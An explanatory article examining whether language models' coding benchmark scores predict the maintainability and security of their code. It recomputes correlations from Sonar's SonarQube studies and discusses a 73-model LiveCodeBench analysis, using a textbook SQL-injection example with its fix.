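# Whether a language model's coding benchmark score predicts the quality and security of its code

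## What a coding benchmark score measures and what it is asked to predict

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automated tests. Researchers give the tasks to a language model, run the programs it writes and report the share that pass. This score has become the usual way to compare models' coding ability. AI companies publish it in their release announcements, and engineering teams look it up on public leaderboards when they choose a coding assistant. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that such leaderboards rank models mainly by functional tests, which check whether a program does what the task describes, and that security rarely affects the ranking.

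When a team adopts a language model, other programmers will need to read and change the model's code after it has been tested, and strangers may attack the code once it is online. Whether a high benchmark score predicts how maintainable and secure the code will be is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the score measures.

### From a task to a verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems. One problem is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers at even positions. Python counts positions from zero, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the even positions hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12.

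The model receives a prompt consisting of the function's first line and a short description in English with a few worked examples. It then writes the body. Because a language model picks each piece of text partly at random, the same prompt can yield a different program each time, and researchers usually draw several. Two of them might look like this:

```python
def solution(lst):      # program A
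    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)

def solution(lst):      # program B
    return sum(lst[::2])
```

The expression `lst[::2]` takes every second element, starting with the first. Program B adds these up without checking that they are odd.

Next, a script runs both programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and compares their output with the expected answers. These comparisons are the unit tests. Both programs correctly return 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and 9 for a list of five 3s. For 30, 13, 24, 321, program A correctly returns 0, but program B returns 54. A program has to pass every test to pass the task, so program B fails and gets no credit for the two tests it passed.

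Without the third list, program B would have counted as correct. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and "correct" means only that the program gave the right output on those few inputs. Nobody reads the code, so program A would get the same mark if it were three hundred lines long with meaningless variable names. Chen and colleagues had good reasons to score programs with tests. Many different programs can do the same job, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to tell whether it works, and developers also rely on tests before they accept new code.

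### From verdicts to a score

The standard summary of these verdicts is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs sampled for a task passes its functional tests. Suppose that a model writes n programs for a task and that c of them pass. Chen and colleagues then compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over all tasks.

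If 4 of 10 programs pass, the formula gives 1 − 6/10, or 0.40, for k = 1. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten programs and 20 ways to choose three of the six failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if each attempt is instead treated as an independent 40% chance, which gives 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. They drew 200 programs per task to keep the random error of their own estimate small.

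The same ten programs thus score 0.40 or 0.83 depending on k, so a score quoted without its k is hard to interpret. Pass@3 applies to a user who can tell which of three programs works, for instance by running a test suite, while a developer who accepts the first suggestion gets pass@1. Here, "functional score" means the share of benchmark tasks for which a model's code passes the functional tests.

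### What the main benchmarks contain, and how much room they have left

Each HumanEval problem requires a single Python function. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) contains 974 beginner-level Python tasks with three tests each, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026). *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) reports that solutions in both sets typically take fewer than 20 lines. MultiPL-E translates HumanEval into 18 programming languages, according to *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026). LiveCodeBench collects problems from the competition and interview-practice sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and checks Python solutions against hidden tests.

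SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*), drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real issue, such as a bug report, and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change that code to resolve the issue. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two sets of tests used for scoring. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model sees neither set, and its change counts only if every test passes. Most companies report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for faults.

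Several of these benchmarks are close to saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task in them. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) reports that frontier models score 95% or above on HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. The evaluation firm Vals AI no longer runs LiveCodeBench on new models. In its September 2026 ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.52%, and the top twelve models are within three percentage points of each other (Vals AI, *LiveCodeBench*, 2026). On SWE-bench, GPT-4 without supporting software solved under 2% of the original tasks in October 2023. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95% on the Verified subset (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

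OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of these tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that was not in the task description. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of the official fixes or task descriptions from memory, so the models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and the research institute Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

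OpenAI at first recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Pass rates on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit had suggested that about 30% of those tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, which inflates a model's score, whereas overly strict tests lower it. Michels and colleagues cite a separate audit of the 30 leading SWE-bench systems, which found that about one in five "solved" changes was wrong.

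Saturation limits what a score can predict about any property of a model's code. One percentage point on HumanEval is fewer than two tasks, so if the leading models all score between 95% and 98%, their order depends on a few problems, some of them faulty. Any close match between that order and another quality of their code would be a coincidence. Studying the link between scores and security requires models with widely different scores, or tasks on which the leading models' results still differ.

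### Maintainability, reliability and security

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) distinguish three properties of code that a functional score does not measure. Maintainability is how easily people can understand, modify and extend the code. Reliability is how likely it is to run without failure under expected conditions, including on inputs that no test covered. Security concerns faults that could expose data, corrupt it or make a service unavailable.

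The easiest way to look for problems of all three kinds is static analysis, which checks source code against a list of rules without running it. Huang and colleagues used three common tools. Pylint reports style violations, needlessly complicated structure and mistakes in Python code. Radon calculates measures of size and complexity. SonarQube sorts its findings under maintainability, reliability and security. Longer programs give these tools more code to flag, so researchers often convert the count into an issue density, the number of findings per hundred or thousand lines. A 10-line program with six findings has a higher density (60 per hundred lines) than a 40-line program with twelve (30 per hundred lines).

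Many maintainability findings are code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change without making it fail. A typical example is a block of twenty lines pasted into three places, because any later correction has to be made in all three copies. Another common measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it equals the number of branching points plus one, so a function with two `if` statements and one loop has a complexity of 4. Huang and colleagues caution that a low value does not by itself mean the code is good, because a program that leaves half the task undone also has few branches.

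In security, a weakness is a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of one that an attacker can exploit. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains a numbered catalogue of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE. For example, CWE-117 is log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's log by inserting line breaks. CWE-190 is integer overflow, an arithmetic error typical of the language C.

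One of the best-known entries is CWE-89, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs put queries to databases. The following function is meant to return the numbers of all users with a given name:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return [row[0] for row in db.execute(query)]
```

Suppose that the database holds Alice as user 1 and Bob as user 2. One unit test looks up Alice and expects 1; another looks up Carol and expects an empty list. The function passes both. Now an attacker types the following into the name field:

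```text
x' OR '1'='1
```

The apostrophe after the x closes the quoted name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query. The condition becomes "the name is x, or 1 equals 1", which is true of every row, so the function returns every user in the table. The programmer can fix this in one line by writing a placeholder in the query and passing the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as an instruction.

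```python
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both versions get the same functional score. Both are also short and easy to read, so a tool that looks only for code smells would find little wrong with the unsafe one. A static-analysis rule against building queries out of strings would catch it, and so would a security test, which runs the program on an attack input and fails it if the attack works. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that static analysis misses insecure code that matches no rule and cannot show that a flagged weakness does harm when the program runs, while a security test covers only the attacks that its designers thought of.

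Functional tests can still catch some security flaws. A test with the name O'Brien would have exposed the fault in `find_user`, because the apostrophe breaks the query and the function crashes. So it is plausible that models that handle awkward inputs well also write safer code, though how far this holds in practice has to be measured.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

"The score predicts security" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

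A buyer choosing between vendors relies on the claim that models with higher functional scores write safer code. To test it, researchers measure the functional score and code security of several models and check whether the two rise together. Sonar, which sells SonarQube, found no correlation when it made such a comparison.

The claim about programs is that code which passes its functional tests is likely to be safe. This depends on the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of functionally correct programs, as judged by those tests, that fail the security tests. It does not depend on how models rank. A reviewer who approves any code that passes its functional tests is relying on this rate being low.

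The claim about upgrades is that a new version that scores higher than its predecessor also writes more secure code. This can be false even if higher-scoring models generally write more secure code, since a trend across many models allows exceptions. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that some newer versions did worse on particular security weaknesses that their predecessors had handled well.

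This example uses invented figures to show the differences. Four models each write one program for each of 100 tasks. Cedar 2 is the successor to Cedar 1.

| Model | Programs that pass the functional tests | Of these, programs that fail a security test | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Birch | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Cedar 1 | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Cedar 2 | 90 | 45 | 50% |

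The two strongest models in this table have lower vulnerability rates than the two weakest, so the claim about models holds fairly well. The claim about programs fails badly, because roughly half of each model's working programs are insecure. The claim about upgrades also fails, since Cedar 2 scores ten points higher than Cedar 1 but has a higher vulnerability rate.

If the values in the last column were 4%, 2%, 5% and 3% instead, nearly every working program would be safe, and upgrading from Cedar 1 to Cedar 2 would be an improvement. The functional score still would not help identify the safest model, because the rates would neither rise nor fall consistently with it.

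Whether the upgrade is safer also depends on the definition of "safer". In the table as printed, Cedar 1 produces 44 programs that are both working and secure, and Cedar 2 produces 45. The upgrade is therefore a small gain under the joint score of functional and security tests, which counts per request. But a developer who accepts every program that runs would take in 45 insecure programs from Cedar 2, compared with 36 from Cedar 1.

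## The Sonar study that found no correlation

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler compared the Java code of five language models and found no correlation between a model's functional score and the quality or security of its code. All three work for Sonar and measured quality with SonarQube, which Sonar sells. They conclude that AI-generated code needs static analysis, and Sonar offers SonarQube for this purpose in its press release on the results.

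Sonar has a commercial interest in finding no correlation. It also published most of the underlying figures, so anyone can check its conclusion. But the figures show strong correlations. Models with higher benchmark scores produced more issues in total but fewer per line of code.

### Five models and 4,442 Java tasks

The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet; OpenAI's GPT-4o; Meta's Llama 3.2 90B; and the small open-source model OpenCoder-8B. Each model received the same prompts for 4,442 programming tasks. Sonar set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next piece of text every time. Each model wrote one program per task, so the functional score is a pass@1.

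Sonar ran tests for only 543 of the 4,442 tasks, the Java versions of HumanEval (158 tasks) and MBPP (385 tasks) in the MultiPL-E collection. The other 3,899 tasks come from ComplexCodeEval, a benchmark derived from real open-source projects, and nobody checked whether the programs written for them worked. SonarQube scanned all 4,442 programs against its default set of about 550 Java rules.

The functional score reflects short exercises, while 88% of the scanned programs solve other kinds of tasks. The comparison is sensible for a buyer who wants to know whether a model that does well on exercises also writes clean code elsewhere, but it can't show whether programs that pass their tests are clean.

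| Model | Functional score | Lines of code | Issues | Issues per passing task | Issues per 1,000 lines | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 370,816 | 7,225 | 2.11 | 19.48 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 288,126 | 6,576 | 2.04 | 22.82 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 209,994 | 5,476 | 1.77 | 26.08 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 196,927 | 5,159 | 1.89 | 26.20 | 0.62 |
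| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 120,288 | 3,903 | 1.45 | 32.45 | 0.56 |

The mix of issues hardly differs between the models. Code smells make up 90–93% of each model's total, bugs 5–8% and security vulnerabilities about 2%. The issue total is therefore mostly a count of code smells, many of which are trivial. For example, 661 of OpenCoder-8B's 3,903 issues are empty classes, which SonarQube rates as minor. Each model's code has between 67 and 141 vulnerabilities, and doubling that number would raise the model's issue total by only about 2%.

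### What "issues per passing task" counts

According to the paper's abstract, the study measured quality by the issues in solutions that passed the functional tests. The published figures instead divide the issues in all of a model's solutions by its number of passing tasks. Applying Claude Sonnet 4's score of 77.04% to all 4,442 tasks gives 3,422 passing tasks, and dividing its 7,225 issues by 3,422 gives the 2.11 shown in the table. The same calculation reproduces the figures for the other four models.

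But the 7,225 issues come from all 4,442 programs, including the ones that failed. The figure of 3,422 passing tasks is an extrapolation. Claude Sonnet 4 passed about 418 of the 543 tasks with tests, and the calculation assumes the same pass rate on the ComplexCodeEval tasks. So the figure of 2.11 doesn't measure the average number of issues in a working program from Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper gives no separate count of issues in working programs.

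The measure also depends on the functional score, because it divides issues by the number of passing tasks. If SonarQube found 5,000 issues in each of two models' code for the 4,442 tasks, and one model scored 80% and the other 50%, the first would have 1.41 issues per passing task and the second 2.25. Correlating this measure with the functional score therefore partly correlates the score with its own inverse, which shifts the correlation in the negative direction.

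### Recomputing the correlation

Sabra and colleagues state that there is no correlation but give no coefficient. The coefficients that follow are new calculations from Sonar's published figures and do not come from Sonar. They use the standard Pearson coefficient:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's functional score, y is the quality measure, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the models. The coefficient is +1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Claude Sonnet 4 raises the coefficient for total issues because it is above average on both measures, by 8.8 points and 1,557 issues. OpenCoder-8B also raises it because it is below average on both, by 7.8 points and 1,765 issues.

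The correlation (r) between benchmark score and total issues is +0.94. It is +0.78 for issues per passing task, −0.89 for issues per thousand lines, and −0.91 for vulnerabilities per thousand lines. Depending on the measure, a reader of the same table could report that better models write worse code or that they write cleaner and safer code.

The correlation changes sign because the higher-scoring models write much more code (r is +0.93 between the score and the number of lines). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 3.1 times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B for the same tasks and had 1.9 times as many issues, so it had more issues in total but fewer per line. The result for issues per passing task falls in between, because OpenCoder-8B passed fewer tasks, which raises its figure.

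### Choosing a denominator

For a team that gives a model a fixed list of features, the relevant measure is total issues or, equivalently, issues per task, because somebody has to read, fix or dismiss each issue. By this measure the best-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4, creates the most work, with 1.63 issues per task compared with 0.88 for OpenCoder-8B.

Issues per thousand lines is the better measure of how clean a given page of code is. It is useful for a company that limits issue density in its codebase, or for comparing models that write about the same amount of code. However, padding lowers it, so a model that writes the same program with the same faults in twice as many lines halves its issue density.

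Counting vulnerabilities per line of code exaggerates the difference between two later models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Sarkar reports in *Claude Opus 4.7* that their functional scores are practically the same (82.55% and 82.52%), but that Opus 4.7 wrote 40% fewer lines. Opus 4.7 had 113 vulnerabilities per million lines at the "blocker" level, the highest of SonarQube's four severity levels, compared with 53 for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these rates by the number of lines each model wrote gives about 38 blocker vulnerabilities for Opus 4.7 and 30 for Opus 4.6 on the same set of tasks, a difference of about a quarter.

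For security, the number of vulnerabilities per task is usually more useful to a team, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in a feature, however many harmless lines surround it. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 32 vulnerabilities per thousand tasks and OpenCoder-8B produced 15. This comparison is also flawed, because code that does less has fewer places for a vulnerability. An empty class can't contain an injection flaw, and OpenCoder-8B failed two-fifths of the tasks that Sonar tested. Counting vulnerabilities only in working programs would remove most of this distortion.

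Percentages of a model's own findings are the least useful figures for comparing models. Sabra and colleagues describe hard-coded passwords as especially prevalent in OpenCoder-8B, where they make up 30% of vulnerabilities, compared with 14% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both percentages work out to 20 passwords, and OpenCoder-8B's is higher because it had fewer vulnerabilities of other kinds.

### What five models can establish

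With five data points, a correlation has to be above 0.88 or below -0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If there were no relationship, five randomly chosen models would still produce a correlation that strong one time in twenty. The correlations for total issues, vulnerabilities per line and, narrowly, issues per line pass this threshold, but the correlation for issues per passing task does not.

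That last result is probably the strongest support for Sonar's wording, because issues per passing task is the measure closest to the one in the abstract. But in so small a sample, a correlation can be large without being statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around +0.78 runs from about −0.32 to +0.98, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one. It would be more accurate to say that the study had too few models to tell than that it found no correlation.

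The significant coefficients are uncertain too. The interval for issues per line, −0.99 to −0.04, barely excludes zero. Testing several measures on the same data makes it more likely that some will appear significant by chance. None of the coefficients reaches 0.96, the threshold at the stricter 1% level. The five models are also not independent samples, because two come from the same company and OpenCoder-8B shares an architecture with the Llama family.

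The functional scores are uncertain. Llama 3.2 90B is ahead of OpenCoder-8B by one percentage point, or about six tasks out of 543. Most of the spread between the models comes from the 158 HumanEval tasks, on which scores range from 62% to 96%. On MBPP, scores range from 59% to 69%, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A different mix of exercises could change the order of the models in the middle of the table. A larger sample of models would help, and another comparison covers 73.

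### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4

Sonar also used its data to argue that upgrading to a newer model can make code riskier. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.6 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but SonarQube classed 13.71% of its bugs as blockers, up from 7.10% for the older model. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds newer LLMs introduce more severe coding bugs* (2025) reported this as a 93% increase. That is an increase in the share of bugs, so it could in principle come from a fall in minor bugs with no change in the number of serious ones.

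Sonar's finding about bugs holds for the total number and the number per line of code, as well as for the share. The percentages correspond to about 25 blocker bugs for the older model and 58 for the newer one, Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model wrote 29% more code, but the rate per million lines also rose, from 87 to 156.

However, nearly all of these bugs are of one kind. A single SonarQube rule flags files, streams and network connections that a program opens and may never close. It accounts for 54 of Claude Sonnet 4's 58 blocker bugs, 25 of GPT-4o's 29 and 50 of Llama 3.2 90B's 55. An unclosed file does little harm in a short script, but a server that leaves one open after every request will eventually run out of file handles and stop working. This is a real fault with a standard fix in Java, but it is much narrower than a general increase in severe bugs.

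The evidence that security got worse is much weaker. Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025), the report that first presented these results, states that bugs and vulnerabilities were both almost twice as likely to be blockers in Claude Sonnet 4's code as in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but in its own table the share of vulnerabilities that were blockers rose only from 56.03% to 59.57%. The number of blocker vulnerabilities rose from 65 to 84, but there were 0.23 per thousand lines for both models. Vulnerabilities of all severities fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38 per thousand lines. A team that moved to the newer model would have received more blocker vulnerabilities for the same tasks because it received more code.

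### GPT-5 and the "performance tax"

Sonar soon added a sixth model to the comparison. Sarkar (2025), a marketing manager at the company, reported results for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, where the model does very little intermediate work before it answers. GPT-5 scored 75.37%, second to Claude Sonnet 4. It also wrote the most code, at 490,010 lines, and that code had 13,057 issues, almost twice as many as Claude Sonnet 4's. But only 60 of these issues were vulnerabilities, the fewest of the six models.

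This addition weakens the correlations. For total issues, r falls from +0.94 to +0.69, and for issues per thousand lines it weakens from −0.89 to −0.76. With six models, the threshold for significance is 0.81, so neither is significant any longer. The correlation between the functional score and the total number of vulnerabilities drops from +0.70 to +0.21.

Sonar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* (2025) then compared four reasoning settings of GPT-5. This design is useful because only the amount of reasoning varies, while the model and tasks stay the same.

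| GPT-5 setting | Functional score | Lines of code | Issues | Issues per passing task | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 75.37% | 490,010 | 13,057 | 3.90 | 26.6 | $22 |
| Low | 80.50% | 561,325 | 13,887 | 3.88 | 24.7 | $47 |
| Medium | 81.96% | 611,112 | 16,629 | 4.57 | 27.2 | $64 |
| High | 81.78% | 727,154 | 19,968 | 5.50 | 27.5 | $189 |

Increasing reasoning from minimal to low raised the score by five points but barely changed the number of issues per passing task. Increasing it from medium to high did not change the score but produced 19% more code and 20% more issues. A maintainer would notice that increase straight away, but it does not show up in the score or in the issue density, which stays between 24.7 and 27.5 at every reasoning level.

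Adding all four settings to the original five models gives an r of +0.85 for total issues, +0.81 for issues per passing task and −0.40 for issues per thousand lines. The first two exceed 0.67, the usual threshold for statistical significance with nine data points. But that threshold is meant for independent points, and four of these nine come from the same model.

Sonar's October 2025 summary for executives, *3 LLM coding flaws all leaders need to know*, reports a "clear correlation" between a model's benchmark score and the complexity of its code, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of "no correlation". It argues that higher-scoring models imitate senior engineers by adding safeguards and handling rare cases, which makes their code longer, harder to review and more prone to subtle bugs. It calls the resulting burden on developers the "LLM Performance Tax".

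The original five models support the claim about length (r = +0.93), but the summary's main example, GPT-5, is a poor one. At the minimal setting, GPT-5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4 but wrote 32% more code, and Sarkar had pointed out two months earlier that it broke the trend. The summary also describes GPT-5's output as three times as long and three times as complex as OpenCoder-8B's, but by Sonar's own counts it is four times as long and eight times as complex. Complexity here means cognitive complexity, a SonarQube measure that gives extra weight to nested branches and loops because people find them hard to follow.

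### The models of 2026

Sonar now publishes its results on a leaderboard. According to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, the functional score still comes only from HumanEval and MBPP, while the quality measures cover all the code, including about 3,900 ComplexCodeEval tasks. The leaderboard reports issues per line, whereas the 2025 paper emphasised issues per passing task. For the original five models, that change alone would have turned a positive relationship into a negative one.

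The functional scores were already close together when the leaderboard launched. Sarkar's *New data on code quality* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 83.62% with 44 blocker vulnerabilities per million lines, Gemini 3 Pro at 81.72% with 66, GPT-5.2 High at 80.66% with 16, and GPT-5.1 High at about 80% with 53. GPT-5.2 High and Gemini 3 Pro, which had the fewest and the most of these vulnerabilities, differ by about one percentage point in functional score.

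Two evaluations from August 2026 contain enough detail to repeat the full calculation on newer models. Sonar (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* (Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar) compares two versions of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. The tasks are nearly identical to those of 2025. For the three OpenAI models, each vulnerability count in the table is the published density multiplied by the lines of code.

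| Model | Functional score | Lines of code | Issues per 1,000 lines | Vulnerabilities per million lines | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.6% | 916,813 | 20.52 | 251 | 230 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9% | 391,456 | 17.74 | 314 | 123 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.99% | 750,198 | 18.52 | 197 | 148 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.96% | 617,132 | 24.27 | 203 | 125 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.66% | 702,720 | 17.62 | 68 | 48 |

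The correlations with the functional score look quite different from those of the original five:

| Measure | Five models of the 2025 paper | Five models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.93 | +0.46 |
| Total issues | +0.94 | +0.45 |
| Issues per passing task | +0.78 | +0.30 |
| Issues per 1,000 lines | −0.89 | +0.03 |
| Total vulnerabilities | +0.70 | +0.93 |
| Vulnerabilities per line | −0.91 | +0.62 |
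| Cognitive complexity per line | +0.74 | −0.86 |

Two of the seven coefficients, for vulnerabilities per line and complexity per line, clearly change sign, and the one for issues per thousand lines goes from −0.89 to practically zero. The vulnerability correlation of −0.91 was the strongest evidence from 2025 that better models write safer code, and it is positive in the newer set. The "performance tax" also looks weaker. Higher-scoring models still tend to write more code, but complexity per line now falls as the score rises, and Opus 4.8 has the second-highest score and by far the shortest output.

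In the newer set, only the coefficient for total vulnerabilities passes the 0.88 threshold. As in 2025, models with higher scores produced more total vulnerabilities on the same tasks. But including GPT-5 at its minimal setting had almost eliminated that relationship among the older models, and one significant result out of seven is weak evidence.

The narrow range of scores adds to the uncertainty. Four of the five newer models scored between 78.66% and 82.9%, and a score near 80% on 544 tasks has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. Sonar's figures also change when it repeats an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.38% in *The intelligence paradox*, 82.55% in the comparison with Opus 4.7 and 82.72% in the August 2026 update. Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.5* reported 75 vulnerabilities per million lines for GPT-5.5 over ten runs, and the later evaluation found 68. Shifts of this size can reorder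 models whose scores differ by one point, though they matter little when models differ by 17 points, as they did in 2025.

The two upgrades of 2026 also had different effects on security. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose by 3.3 points and vulnerabilities per line almost tripled. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score rose by 5.7 points and vulnerabilities per line fell by 20%. But Opus 5 wrote 2.3 times as much code, so the total number of vulnerabilities rose from 123 to 230. Sonar warns that comparing vulnerabilities per line is fair only if the extra code is harmless in itself.

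Both upgrades reduced blocker vulnerabilities, the most severe kind, from 77 to 19 per million lines with Opus 5 and from 18 to 9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The total number of blockers also fell in both cases. But vulnerabilities one level below blocker rose from 151 to 195 per million lines with Opus 5 and from 20 to 125 with Sol. Whether the upgrades count as safer therefore depends on how much worse a blocker is than a vulnerability one level down.

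## Maintainability in the code of 73 models

Sonar's comparisons covered too few models to settle whether higher-scoring models write cleaner code. Huang and colleagues compared 73 models using 65,663 Python programs the models had written for LiveCodeBench. The four researchers work at universities in Australia and the United States and, unlike Sonar, do not sell a code scanner. On LiveCodeBench, models with higher functional scores tended to write longer and more complex programs. On HumanEval, however, models with higher scores tended to write cleaner code.

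### Three passes over the same programs

LiveCodeBench's public archive contains ten programs from each model for each of up to 1,055 problems. Huang and colleagues ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on the first program in each set of ten and analysed the results in three ways.

The first analysis includes every program, whether or not it works. This can make weak models look better than they are, because incomplete programs contain little for the tools to flag.

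The second analysis keeps only the programs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests, which removes these unfinished failures. But weaker models pass few of the hard problems, so their averages on those problems are based on few programs.

The third analysis also removes the effect of sheer length. For a group of programs, such as one model's passing programs at one level of difficulty, it calculates

density = 100 × (total findings in the group) / (total source lines in the group)

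Source lines exclude blank lines and comments. The formula divides total findings by total source lines, so longer programs carry more weight. A 10-line program with six findings and a 40-line program with twelve have a combined density of 18/50, or 36 per hundred lines, while the average of their separate densities, 60 and 30, is 45.

The figures for Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show what each step changes:

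| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint findings per program, all programs | 5.18 | 10.50 | 15.30 |
| Pylint findings per program, passing only | 5.19 | 10.24 | 13.87 |
| Source lines per passing program | 11.36 | 25.54 | 41.05 |
| Pylint findings per 100 lines, passing only | 45.68 | 40.08 | 33.78 |
| SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines, passing only | 5.55 | 5.83 | 5.80 |

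Excluding failed programs lowers the Pylint count on hard problems from 15.30 to 13.87. A working solution to a hard problem still has 2.7 times as many Pylint findings as one to an easy problem, but it is also 3.6 times as long, so the density of findings is a quarter lower. This is probably partly because some findings, such as a missing description at the top of the file, can occur only once per program and so add less to the density of a long one. The density of SonarQube's findings hardly changes with difficulty.

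### Differences between models and between programs

Models with higher functional scores generally wrote more lines, comments and branches. Their programs also had more style violations and more signs of needlessly complicated structure, the two kinds of Pylint finding most closely related to maintainability. Pylint's "error" findings, which are definite coding mistakes, generally became rarer as scores rose. Huang and colleagues describe these as trends but give no correlation coefficients, so it is unclear how strong the trends are.

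Programs that passed the tests were also longer on average than those that failed, but they had fewer SonarQube maintainability issues and a higher maintainability index. Radon calculates this index, a score from 0 to 100, from a program's size, complexity and comments.

These results are compatible because a strong model can write longer code than a weak one and still produce failures that are messier than its successes. The mix of tasks may also explain part of the advantage of passing programs, since models pass easy problems more often and the solutions to those are short and have few issues. On hard problems, where this matters less, the advantage is small for Qwen3, whose passing programs average 2.38 SonarQube maintainability issues, compared with 2.65 across all its programs.

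Passing programs may be longer mostly because of which models wrote them. Huang and colleagues give detailed figures for the highest-scoring model from each of ten organisations. For eight of the ten, the passing solutions to hard problems were shorter than the model's average solution, so the failures must have been longer. These models' typical failure is therefore unlikely to be unfinished code.

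The complexity figures are less reliable than those for length. On easy problems, Kimi-k1.6's programs have an average complexity of 8.94 overall and 4.02 among those that pass, although their average length is nearly the same (10.16 and 10.12 source lines). Removing failed programs is very unlikely to halve the complexity while barely changing the length, so the two complexity averages were probably calculated differently.

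Working programs of similar length still differ widely between models, but the size of the difference depends on the tool. On hard problems, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had 127 Pylint findings per hundred lines and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had 32, while SonarQube found almost the same density of maintainability issues in both (4.68 and 4.40). Nearly all of the gap in Pylint findings comes from "warnings", of which Nemotron had almost one per line. That rate suggests a single formatting habit, such as non-standard indentation, which Pylint flags on every line where it occurs and an automatic formatter can correct in seconds.

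### The repeat on HumanEval

Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with the 29 models that were still available. Here, code from higher-scoring models tended to have fewer Pylint findings, fewer SonarQube maintainability issues and a higher maintainability index. These models were also less likely to write longer code than the weaker models.

Task size is a plausible explanation for the difference. HumanEval problems are so small that a thorough solution is barely longer than a careless one. Hard contest problems need more code, and a model that solves them has to write the extra branches that a weaker model leaves out. But 44 of the 73 models also dropped out when the tasks changed, which could account for part of the difference.

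The claim that higher-scoring models write cleaner code is incomplete without the name of the benchmark. A positive result on HumanEval does not hold even on another set of short Python exercises, so a buyer has little reason to expect it to hold on their company's own codebase. The sign of the relationship in Sonar's Java data depended on whether issues were counted per task or per line, and here it also depends on the tasks.

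### Why the security findings were near zero

SonarQube found an average of 0.00 security issues per program for each of the ten models with detailed figures, at every level of difficulty. On HumanEval, it found no security issues.

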